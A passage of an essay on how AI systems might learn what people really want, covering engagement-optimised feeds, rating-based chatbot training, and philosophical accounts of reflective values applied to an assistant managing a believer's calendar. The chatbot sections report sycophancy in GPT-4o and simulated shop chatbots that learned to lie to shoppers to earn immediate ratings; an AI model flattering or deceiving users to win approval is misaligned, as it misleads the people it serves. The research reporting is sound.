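The second term in each formula is the time she spends after she has stopped wanting to be there. It lengthens the visit and reduces her gain by the same amount. If S would be negative, she stays away. With v = 3, the formulas give these results:

| Feed | q | p | Items per visit | Gain per visit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
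| Original | 0.5 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| Interests her for longer | 0.8 | 0 | 5 | 10 |
| Harder to put down | 0.5 | 0.75 | 5 | 1 |
| Harder still | 0.5 | 0.8 | 6 | 0 |

The company can count items but can't observe the gain, so it can't tell the second feed from the third. If it keeps making the feed harder to put down, her visits get longer until p passes 0.8, and then she quits. Kleinberg and colleagues note that people who announce they are deleting their accounts are often among the heaviest users.

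The company could learn more by asking her how many items she wanted to see. If she wanted to see two and saw five, three were unwanted. Setting p/(1 − p) equal to 3 gives p = 0.75. But the company shouldn't simply minimise unwanted viewing, because she would have none if she never visited, and posts that are hard to put down may also be worth more to her.

In the model, engagement and satisfaction can also diverge for a user with no impulsive side. A long series of instructional videos may keep her watching when one short video would have taught her as much. Users' regret about long sessions is therefore not by itself evidence that two systems drive their choices. Engagement is a reasonable guide to what users want when no content is very hard to stop consuming and all of it is about equally valuable.

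### What people say they want to see

Kleinberg and colleagues offer a theory. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) report measurements from an audit of Twitter in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*. In February 2023 they recruited 806 American users and collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's algorithm would have shown each user, along with the ten most recent tweets from accounts that user followed. The users then saw all the tweets in random order and answered questions about each one, including whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

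The tweets the algorithm chose expressed more anger than the most recent tweets did (by 0.47 standard deviations) and more hostility towards the other political side (0.24). They also left readers feeling worse about that side (0.17). Users wanted the algorithm's tweets very slightly more overall (0.06), but wanted its political tweets less (0.18). Twitter had found in its own experiments that the algorithm made people spend more time on the site. So, for political tweets at least, what held people's attention differed from what they said they wanted.

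Milli and colleagues then re-ranked about twenty tweets for each user by that user's stated preferences and kept the top ten. These tweets were less angry and partisan than the algorithm's selection, and they made readers happier. But nearly all the reduction in partisanship came from removing tweets by the other side. Hostility towards the reader's own side fell, while hostility towards the other side stayed about the same.

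This finding conflicts with the expectation that the reflective layer is fair-minded. Milli and colleagues suggest that favouring one's own political side may be partly deliberate. They contrast this with an earlier study of Facebook, in which ranking by stated preferences reduced people's exposure to their own racial or religious group. However, the re-ranking was exploratory and drew on only twenty tweets, half of which Twitter had picked for engagement. Users might have welcomed civil tweets from opponents if there had been more of them. When Milli and colleagues broke ties in favour of less hostile tweets, hostility fell sharply without the extra exposure to the user's own side, but the researchers chose that rule, not the users.

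A more recent study suggests that some kinds of behaviour reflect people's values well. In *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) asked 715 American users of X (formerly Twitter) about values such as tradition, caring and achievement, and used a language model to detect the same values in posts. Users tended to follow accounts that expressed the values they held (an average correlation of 0.30). When the algorithm chose among posts from those accounts, it tended to promote values the users cared less about (−0.15). This mismatch was larger for Democrats than for Republicans, and in a repeat of the study the algorithm's choices very slightly matched Republicans' values.

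Likes and reposts also fitted people's stated values, but replies fitted them much less well, perhaps because people reply to posts that annoy them. Code that Twitter released in 2023 gave a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like. The evidence on replies is limited. Only 149 participants supplied usable likes, reposts or replies, and Epstein and colleagues have not tested whether replying causes the mismatch. If it does, a company could improve its feed by giving less weight to replies, without a survey or a theory of impulses.

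### Chatbots and the thumbs-up button

OpenAI ran into a similar problem in April 2025, when it updated GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. The new version was *sycophantic*, meaning it tried too hard to please. It flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company's early assessment was that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

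Before release, a small group of users seemed to like the new model, while some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI went with the users and released the update, then began withdrawing it within days. In its first statement on the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI admitted that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and said it planned to weight long-term satisfaction heavily. OpenAI had changed several things at once, so the episode can't show how much of the sycophancy came from the ratings.

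*RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) uses a simulated shop to isolate the effect of when users give feedback. It trained small language models to advise shoppers who couldn't see the products' features. A suitable purchase scores the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price paid, so paying $500 when $400 would have done scores 0.8. Buying nothing scores 0, and buying something unsuitable scores −1. Suppose a shopper needs a television with 8K resolution and none of the three on sale has it. If the chatbot admits this, she buys nothing. If it falsely tells her that one of them qualifies, she buys it and leaves pleased. Her rating will therefore reward the lie if she gives it at the end of the conversation, and the truth only if she gives it after unpacking the television.

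Waiting for real purchases would be slow and expensive, so Liang and colleagues had a larger language model play the shopper, simulate the outcome and give the rating. In the simulations, chatbots trained on immediate ratings got better and better ratings while the shoppers' scores fell below zero. The researchers then tested two trained chatbots on 200 people, who rated the service before and after learning whether their purchase met the requirement.

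| Average result | Chatbot trained on immediate ratings | Chatbot trained on ratings in hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Score | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Rate of regret | 64% | 23% |

The immediate ratings barely differ between the two chatbots, although one was misleading its customers. Rating in hindsight works here because the chatbot can change what a shopper expects from a product but not the product itself. Even a simulated outcome helps, as long as the simulation doesn't depend on what the chatbot told her.

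However, the experimenters told these shoppers what they needed, and their only problem was false information, not inner conflict. The smoker, by contrast, knows what is in the packet. If the assistant asks her to rate a cigarette in hindsight, her answer may depend on whether it asks ten minutes later, the next morning, or after a bad X-ray, and the method doesn't specify which moment to use.

### Later ratings from real users

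Researchers have since begun to collect delayed ratings outside the laboratory. In *Stayin' Aligned Over Time*, Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave eight people a browser extension that asked them to rate a chatbot's answers. It asked again when a related email suggested that they might have acted on an answer, on average about 44 hours later. Of the 71 answers rated twice, 40 received a different trust rating the second time, and 32 of those ratings were lower. One participant had confidently told colleagues about a workplace policy based on a chatbot's answer, then learned that the policy had been repealed.

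Of the five reported qualities, only trust showed a statistically significant change (p = 0.045), and that change would not have been significant after correcting for five comparisons. Being asked repeatedly may also have made people more critical, as one participant reported. Still, this is evidence from ordinary use that immediate ratings can be too generous, even though most of the conversations were about homework.

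The user's next message is an easier source of hindsight to obtain. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) gives the example of someone who asks for a yes or no, gets something else, and complains. The method compares the probability of each word in the model's answer with what it would have been if the model had already seen the complaint. Training then discourages the words that become less likely. This assumes that a follow-up message reveals what was wrong with the answer, but people are often too polite to say.

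*Learning through Discernment* (2026) shows that politeness can mislead a learner. A small model learned shopping tasks from the reactions of simulated users, some of whom thanked it warmly for trying but left without what they wanted. In three of five runs, the model mistook one to three of these polite exits for successes on the first night of training. Its scores in those runs fell to between 0 and 3 the next day and never recovered, while the other two runs reached 55 and 57. At least 96% of what the three failed runs learned came from failed attempts. Although the users were simulated, the mistake is another example of the planner problem, caused here by a wrong assumption about how users express satisfaction.

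Waiting longer doesn't help people who never discover that something went wrong. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) examined over 500,000 user-rated conversations with Anthropic's Claude. Conversations in which Claude risked distorting users' beliefs, making moral judgements for them or scripting their personal decisions got more thumbs-up ratings than average. Ratings were well below average when users had acted on such advice, for example by sending a message Claude had drafted, and regretted it. This is partly because the researchers often used regret to identify these cases. But ratings were still above average when users had come to believe something false, and most of those users expressed no regret.

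The system can also change the preferences that later ratings are supposed to reveal. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026) found in experiments that people who had shared their feelings with an AI became more likely to choose an AI over a person the next time. The experiments measured this immediately afterwards, so the effect may fade. If it lasts, the chatbot may have partly produced the contentment a user reports after a year with it.

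### Two kinds of evidence

None of these methods uses a theory of brain layers, so each would perform the same if impulse and reflection took place in the same part of the brain. Evans and colleagues use a discount rate, Kleinberg and colleagues use two probabilities, and the others compare clicks with surveys or early ratings with late ones.

Most of these algorithms combine two kinds of evidence, such as choices and statements, that are distorted in different ways. Suppose a smoker's purchases show a pull of 8 towards cigarettes, which combines their value to her on reflection with an extra push from impulse. Her purchases alone don't show how much of the 8 comes from each. If she tells an assistant that cigarettes are worth 3 to her, and that is accurate, the push from impulse is 5. But if her doctor is in the room and she understates their value by 2 to please him, they are worth 5 to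 her and the push is only 3. Her answer is still useful, because whatever distorts it is probably different from the impulse that affects her purchases.

Evans's algorithm seems to be an exception because it uses only choices. But most of its information comes from choices made under different conditions, such as setting out for the café from a distance and stopping at the shop door.

Brain science can still help a designer decide which choices to compare, such as those made with and without a cue in view, or before and after the outcome changes.

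The methods use better evidence to infer different things. Kleinberg and colleagues treat the preferences of the user's reflective side as the real ones, while Liang and colleagues use the user's satisfaction once the facts are known. *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI* (2026) recommends that developers aim for long-term well-being, including people's relationships and their capacity to think for themselves. For the smoker, all three may favour quitting. Her brother has considered the risks and would rather smoke, so an assistant serving his considered preference would order the cigarettes, but one serving his long-term well-being might not.

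## Whether reflective values should have authority

An assistant that serves a person's considered preferences needs a reason to rank them above her other preferences. The reason seems obvious when a smoker on reflection wants to quit, because most people agree that quitting would be good for her, but it is less obvious when the considered preference seems worse than the impulse.

Martin belongs to a strict church, has thought hard about its teachings, and believes them. One teaching is that members should drop friends who leave the faith. His oldest friend left three years ago. Martin still plays chess with him every Thursday, looks forward to it all week, and goes home ashamed. He has told his AI assistant that he wants to live by his creed. Should the assistant put Thursday's game in his calendar?

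### Desires about desires

*Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (Frankfurt, 1971) makes the best-known case for giving reflective values authority. A first-order desire is a desire to do something, such as take a drug. A second-order desire is a desire to have, or not to have, some other desire. Frankfurt was most interested in what he called *second-order volitions*, in which a person wants a particular desire to be the one that moves her to act. A person can have a second-order desire without a second-order volition. For example, a doctor who treats addicts might want to feel a craving for their drug, to understand them better, without wanting the craving to make him take it.

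Frankfurt described three addicts with the same physical condition, all of whom always end up taking the drug.

- The unwilling addict hates his addiction. He wants the drug and wants to refrain, and he wants the second desire to win. When it loses, he can say that a force other than his own moved him.
- The wanton addict may also have both desires, but doesn't care which of them wins. Frankfurt thought that animals and very young children are wantons too.
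- The willing addict is delighted with his condition. If his craving began to fade, he would try to restore it.

The smoker resembles the unwilling addict, and her brother is closer to the willing one. On Frankfurt's account, they differ in which desire each has sided with.

By the same reasoning, Martin has sided with his creed. He wants to act on his wish to obey it, so when he gives in to his affection for his friend every Thursday, he is much like the unwilling addict who gives in to the drug. An assistant that followed this reasoning would leave the game off his calendar.

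Frankfurt noted that a person may form second-order volitions capriciously, with no serious thought about what is at stake, and that they need not express a moral view. They show which desires a person wants to act on, but her reasons for wanting this may be bad.

### Why the higher desire should win

In *Free Agency*, Watson (1975) asked why a desire about desires should have any special claim to represent the person. It is one more desire, so adding it to a conflict is "just to increase the number of contenders". Martin might not care which of his second-order desires wins, which would make him a wanton one level up. If a third-order desire is needed to settle that, the same question arises about it, and so on without end.

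Frankfurt anticipated the regress and argued that when someone commits himself decisively to a desire, the commitment "resounds" through all the higher orders and leaves no further question to ask. Watson thought this was arbitrary, since it amounts to refusing to go any higher. He added that if decisive commitment ends the regress, it could just as well be a commitment to a course of action, and the hierarchy of desires would be unnecessary.

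Watson distinguishes desiring something from valuing it. A squash player who is losing badly may want to smash his opponent in the face with the racquet but see no value in doing so, not even a small value that other considerations outweigh. According to Watson, a person's values are the principles and ends that he would set out in a cool and honest moment as making up a good and defensible life. People usually begin by asking what is worth doing, and their wishes about their own desires follow from the answer.

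Watson's account is an improvement for value learning because an assistant can ask Martin what he thinks is worth doing, whereas few people have ready opinions about their second-order volitions. Watson also warned against mistaking upbringing for values. Someone raised to think divorce is wicked may feel guilty about it long after he has stopped seeing any reason against it. His aversion sounds like a moral judgement, but in Watson's sense he doesn't value staying married. So the assistant should find out whether Martin still believes what he was taught or only feels guilty when he goes against it.

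Martin does believe it, so Watson's test also favours cancelling the game. Watson gives values a special place on the grounds that nobody can step back from all of them at once and still have a point of view from which to judge. That seems right, but a person can still step back from any one value. Martin could give up this one teaching and judge the matter from the rest of what he believes, including whatever he believes about loyalty. Watson was also explaining when an action is free, and it takes a further argument to show that someone should stop Martin going because he does not go freely.

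### Frankfurt's later answer

Frankfurt worked on the regress for decades, and *Frankfurt on Identification and Satisfaction* (Peeters, 2016) describes two of his attempts to solve it. In the 1980s he compared a decisive commitment to checking a sum. Someone who has checked it and has no reason to expect a different result can stop without being arbitrary, even though she could keep checking forever. In 1992 he proposed that a person identifies with a desire when she is *satisfied* with it, meaning that she has no inclination to change how things stand. Satisfaction is an absence of unrest rather than a further attitude, so it doesn't need a higher attitude to approve it.

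This test stops the regress but has other problems. The philosopher David Velleman objected that a depressed person may also have no inclination to change anything. Peeters adds that someone satisfied in this sense looks uncomfortably like the wanton, who doesn't care. The test also doesn't settle the case of Martin, who is restless whichever way he leans.

Frankfurt's *Taking Ourselves Seriously and Getting It Right* (2005) offers a more promising answer. He argues that having a desire gives a person a problem to resolve, but not yet a reason to act. Suppose a father who adores his son suddenly has an urge to kill him. It would be absurd to think that the father has a weak reason to do so, which stronger reasons outweigh. He gives the urge no place among his priorities, and if it ever overpowered him, it would control him without legitimate authority.

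Frankfurt then argues that a person's priorities get their authority from love. He thinks nothing is important in itself, because showing that a thing is important would require showing that it makes an important difference, then that this difference is important, and so on. So what someone should care about depends on what he already does care about, which is a question of fact. People can't choose what they love. Parents' love for their children makes the children valuable to them, rather than being a response to value they have noticed in the children.

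Martin's creed tells him to give up his friend, but he also loves his friend, and on Frankfurt's view love is itself a source of reasons. Even morality is one of the things a person cares about, on this view. The assistant can no longer treat Martin's affection as an outside influence on him. But it can't simply book the game either, because Martin may also love God or his congregation, and Frankfurt gives no way to weigh one love against another.

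He does hold that a person is better off *wholehearted*, with no such conflict inside him. Feldman and Hazlett's *In Defense of Ambivalence* argues against this that ambivalence sometimes contributes to a person's wellbeing. If that is right, an assistant that resolved the conflict in Martin's motives, in either direction, might remove something that is good for him, because his unease may be what keeps him both a believer and a friend.

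### Huckleberry Finn

Huck, in Mark Twain's *Adventures of Huckleberry Finn*, is a famous example of a person whose impulses are better than his principles. He is a white boy from the slave state of Missouri, travelling down the Mississippi with Jim, who has escaped from slavery. As they near free territory, Huck's conscience torments him, because he believes that helping Jim escape is stealing from Miss Watson, who never did Huck any harm. He decides to turn Jim in and feels better at once. But when two slave hunters ask whether the man on his raft is black or white, Huck can't bring himself to tell the truth and says the man is white. Afterwards he thinks he has been weak and wicked.

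Bennett (1974), in *The Conscience of Huckleberry Finn*, points out that Huck has arguments for betraying Jim but none for protecting him, only a sick feeling when Jim praises him for keeping his promise. If reflection had authority simply because it is reflection, Huck ought to have turned Jim in.

Bennett compares Huck with Heinrich Himmler, who ran the Nazi extermination camps. Himmler told his officers that the killing was a hard duty, and praised them for carrying it out while remaining "decent fellows". He suffered from nausea and stomach convulsions, which his doctor attributed to a divided mind. Bennett concludes that Himmler did have a morality, though a vile one, and that it overrode his sympathies. An adviser who helped Himmler overcome his squeamishness and act on his considered principles would have helped him commit murder.

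Huck and the smoker give a value learner the same pattern of evidence. Each states a principle, acts against it, and regrets doing so. If H is the strength of the principle and C the strength of the opposing feeling, the same formula, 1/(1 + exp(H − C)), gives the probability that Huck protects Jim and the probability that the smoker buys a packet. A learner that always trusts what people conclude on reflection would help the smoker quit, but it would also hand Jim over. If it always trusted the opposing feeling instead, it would protect Jim but keep buying the smoker cigarettes.

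Bennett wants people to test their principles against their sympathies and revise the principles when the conflict becomes intolerable, as the poet Wilfred Owen did after watching men die in gas attacks. But he doesn't give his sympathies a "blank cheque" to override his principles. For example, he thinks a mother whose sick child screams at the sight of the doctor should hand the child over anyway.

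One could reply that Huck was merely lucky, since if he were soft-hearted about anyone in chains, he would have freed a murderer too. In *Moral Worth*, Arpaly instead reads Huck as acting for a good reason without knowing that it is one. During their weeks on the raft, Huck keeps noticing things that show Jim to be a person like himself, and he even apologises to him, which his society would have thought absurd. He never concludes that Jim is a person like himself, but he is responding to that fact, which is what makes betrayal wrong. Arpaly thinks such people are common, and mentions the student who waves a copy of *Atlas Shrugged* and preaches selfishness, then loses sleep helping his friends.

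On this reading, the feeling carries information that the reflection missed. Some philosophers go further and say that the real self consists of what a person truly cares about, even if he doesn't endorse it or know about it. *Inverse enkrasia and the real self* calls such theories "anti-reflectivist". On these theories, Martin's assistant should book the game if three years of Thursdays show what he cares about. By the same reasoning, the smoker's purchases might show that she cares about cigarettes, so these theories need a way to distinguish caring from craving.

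In *Huckleberry Finn's Conscience*, Clarke (2020) objects that Bennett and Arpaly don't consider how Huck treats Jim later in the novel. After slave hunters catch Jim and lock him in a cabin, Huck could easily free him. Instead, he joins his friend Tom Sawyer in a game of escape that lasts three weeks. They fill the cabin with rats, snakes and spiders, and hide a piece of a brass candlestick in Jim's food, which damages his teeth. Huck is pleased with how well it works. Earlier, when Jim says that he will have his own children stolen out of slavery if he has to, Huck sympathises with their owner.

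So Huck's sympathies come partly from his bad principles, and can't be relied on to correct them. Clarke takes the novel to show why people need conscious moral deliberation. He notes that Huck did question some of his society's practices, such as selling members of a family separately, so Huck was capable of more thought than Bennett allows. Huck gives up deliberating about right and wrong after the scene with the slave hunters, and the cruelty comes later.

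Clarke's evidence is a strong reason not to trust feeling instead of reflection, but it doesn't restore the authority of Huck's original conclusion. If better deliberation would have changed his mind, the conclusion he would have reached is the one that deserves trust, and someone has to decide what counts as better deliberation.

### Preference purification

Economists face a practical version of this problem. People's choices depend on things that seem irrelevant, such as where a cafeteria puts the cake, so choices alone are a poor guide to what would make people better off. Many behavioural economists try to work out what people would have chosen if they had made no errors, an approach called *preference purification*. In 2003, Cass Sunstein and Richard Thaler described inferior decisions as decisions that people would change if they had complete information, unlimited cognitive abilities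 and no lack of self-control.

Bleichrodt, Pinto and Wakker (2001) proposed a method of this kind for medical decisions. Suppose a woman with a bad knee says that she would accept an operation only if it had at least a 95% chance of restoring full health, where the alternative is death. With full health worth 1 and death worth 0, standard theory puts the value u of life with the bad knee at 0.95. But people tend to count losses more heavily than gains. If she counts them twice as heavily, and compares both outcomes with her present state, her answer implies

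0.95 × (1 − u) = 2 × 0.05 × u,

which gives u of about 0.90. Now a surgeon offers an operation with a 92% chance of success. By her own answer she should refuse it, and by her purified preferences she should accept. The recommendation depends on whether her extra fear of loss is an error or part of what she cares about.

Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference Purification and the Inner Rational Agent*, argue that the method relies on a picture of the person for which there is no evidence. In this picture, each of us has a perfectly rational inner agent with complete and consistent preferences, and a faulty psychological shell that distorts its instructions. They imagine someone who takes whichever of cake and fruit is more prominently displayed. Even with full information, perfect reasoning and perfect self-control, he may still feel more like cake when the cake is in front,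 without having made any mistake in reasoning. If so, removing his errors doesn't uncover a hidden ranking of cake and fruit, because he never had one.

In *On the Econ Within* (2016), the philosopher Daniel Hausman replied that economists can correct particular mistakes without believing in an inner agent. If someone orders a dish because she misread the menu, we know what to correct. Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel had already developed a method that can leave some options unranked. They set aside choices made under a misunderstanding, and rank one option above another only if the remaining choices don't contradict each other. The method may give no ranking for the cake and the fruit.

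This is a good defence of correcting false beliefs, but it means giving up on settling every conflict. Suppose Martin cancels the game when his assistant asks on Sunday after church, but confirms it when asked on Wednesday, and he understands the options equally well on both days. Bernheim and Rangel's method then gives no ranking. Sunstein and Thaler's test gives one if going to the game is a lapse of self-control, but the dispute is about whether it is a lapse.

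### Extrapolating what people would want

In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early researcher on AI safety, suggested that a very powerful AI should act on what humanity would want under better conditions. He gave the example of Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A, not knowing that the diamond is in box B. Giving Fred box A would follow his instruction but wouldn't get him the diamond.

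Yudkowsky's better conditions go beyond correcting people's factual beliefs. His proposed system would predict what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more the people they wished to be, and had grown up further together. It should act where their extrapolated wishes agree, and hold back where they conflict or the prediction is too uncertain. He used *spread* for uncertainty about what a person would end up wanting and *muddle* for contradictions among that person's wishes.

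The proposal was for humanity as a whole, but its conditions can also be applied to one man, and in Martin's case they lead to different results. If he knew more, he might learn that his church's teaching rests on a mistranslation and go to the game untroubled. If he were more the person he wishes to be, he would be devout enough to stay at home. Growing up further together with other people might make him less strict if they included some who had left the faith, or stricter if they were his congregation. A designer has to decide how much of each condition to apply and in what order. The order matters because if Martin first becomes more devout, he may distrust the scholars who would have corrected the translation.

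Yudkowsky's instruction to hold back is sensible when the results diverge. In a calendar, though, a blank Thursday is also a decision.

### Armstrong's synthesis

Stuart Armstrong and Mindermann proved that behaviour alone can't separate a person's values from her irrationality. Armstrong later set out a plan for supplying the assumptions needed to tell them apart in *Synthesising a Human's Preferences into a Utility Function* (2019). The plan starts from the thoughts people actually have and stays much closer to them than Yudkowsky's proposal does.

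1. The system collects *partial preferences*. These are comparisons a person makes in his head between two simple situations, with most details left out. Martin thinks "it would be sad if he sat there alone", and at another time "a faithful man would stop going". The system can also put brief hypothetical questions to him, to bring out preferences he has but hasn't yet thought about.
2. Each partial preference gets a weight according to how strongly he holds it, and the system puts them on a common scale.
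3. The system collects *meta-preferences*, which are preferences about his preferences or about how to combine them. They raise or lower the weights of the preferences they concern.
4. It combines everything into a single utility function, extending each comparison to similar situations that he has never considered.
5. Further safeguards keep the result from drifting too far from the person he is now. Armstrong aims for an adequate result, and doesn't assume that there is one correct answer to find.

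When preferences conflict, the outcome depends on their weights. To simplify, suppose Martin's wish to see his friend has a weight of 6 and his wish to obey has a weight of 4. Without meta-preferences, the assistant books the game. But Martin also has a meta-preference that his attachment to unbelievers should count for less. If this meta-preference reduces the first weight by a fraction m, that weight becomes 6(1 − m), which falls below 4 when m exceeds one third. The assistant then no longer books the game.

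| Effect of the meta-preferences | Friendship | Creed | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | 4 | Book the game |
| Reduce the friendship's weight by a quarter | 4.5 | 4 | Book the game |
| Reduce the friendship's weight by half | 3 | 4 | Leave it out |
| Reduce both weights by half | 3 | 2 | Book the game |

The last row applies if Martin also dislikes the thought of being someone who drops a friend when told to, so that he has a meta-preference against each side. Frankfurt's early theory corresponds to setting m to 1, so that a disowned desire counts for nothing, and a theory that ignores endorsement corresponds to setting it to 0. Armstrong's plan has the advantage of allowing values in between and making the designer write the number down, but it doesn't determine which number is right. Martin may have preferences about the number too, but those would be further meta-preferences that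 need their own weights, which is Watson's regress again. Armstrong escapes it by having the designer choose where to stop.

### Replacing preferences with values and roles

Some researchers think the search for the right weights is a mistake. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues argue that preferences leave out the meaning of what people value, and that some values can't be measured on a common scale. If so, scoring friendship 6 and faith 4 would be falsely precise. They propose that an AI system instead follow standards that suit its social role and that the people it affects could agree on.

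A good human secretary would book the game if Martin asked her to, remind him of church meetings, and keep her views on his friend to herself. She doesn't need to know which layer of his motivation a request comes from. Her example seems to me useful for setting limits on the assistant, but not for judging the friendship.

Martin's friend and his congregation both have a stake in the standards, which may depend on which of them takes part in the negotiation. Levine, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment*, suggest that an AI system estimate what the affected parties would agree to if they reasoned well, using shortcuts when a full estimate would take too much effort. This gives the friend a say, unlike the methods based on Martin's own preferences.

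Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024) also focus on the individual, but they ask about values instead of preferences. In *What Are Human Values, and How Do We Align AI to Them?*, a language model interviews people about a difficult question and tries to learn what they pay attention to when they choose well, rather than which slogans they endorse. It summarizes each answer on a short "values card". People then read about someone who moves from one value to another in a given situation, and judge whether that person has become wiser. These judgements form the links of a *moral graph*, and the values that many links lead to count as the wisest for that situation.

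They tried this with a representative sample of 500 Americans and three deliberately divisive questions, including one about advice on abortion. Most participants (89.1%) felt the process represented them well, and 89% thought the final graph was fair even if their own value had not come out as the wisest. Values from people with relevant experience, such as women who had sought advice about abortion, often ranked at the top, although nobody had labelled these people as experts.

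These results are encouraging for a method that has to win people's consent. They don't show that the values at the top were wiser, because the only measure of wisdom was the participants' own judgement. In Huck's Missouri, most white participants would probably have thought he became less wise when he moved from respect for property to loyalty to Jim. Martin's interview might reveal that he attends both to whether his friend can speak freely with him and to whether he himself is being honest before God. A graph drawn from the general public's judgements might then lead from strict obedience to loyalty, and one drawn from his congregation's might lead the other way.

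*Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025), which several of these researchers co-wrote, calls for "thick models of value". These would let AI systems and institutions distinguish lasting values from passing preferences and apply those values in new situations. But Martin's faith and his friendship have both lasted for decades, so that distinction doesn't resolve his difficulty.

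### What a brain scan could add

As with the smoker's craving, anatomical findings can't settle whether Martin's affection or his obedience should prevail without a premise about which kind of motive deserves authority. Suppose neuroscientists found that his affection depends on attachment circuits he shares with other mammals, and his obedience on planning in the prefrontal cortex. His pastor might say this proves the affection is a mere animal instinct, while his friend might say it proves the affection is the deeper motive. Suppose instead that they traced his obedience to an innate drive for approval, which Byrnes's model allows just as it allows an innate source for compassion. The friend could then call the obedience a mere animal instinct, and the pastor could call it the deeper motive.

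Scientific findings can still correct mistakes of fact. If Martin learned that his shame followed his pastor's phone calls and vanished when he was away from home, he would know more about where it comes from and might reconsider the teaching. He would still have to decide whether he should give up a belief that depends on those calls or needs help to keep it.

The assistant has to act on Monday. It could book the game and ask Martin about it, because he can cancel an evening of chess more easily than he can repair a friendship. But that reasoning treats the loss of a friend as the worse mistake, and Martin's church teaches that each visit endangers his soul. An assistant that books the game by default should tell him so and let him change the default.
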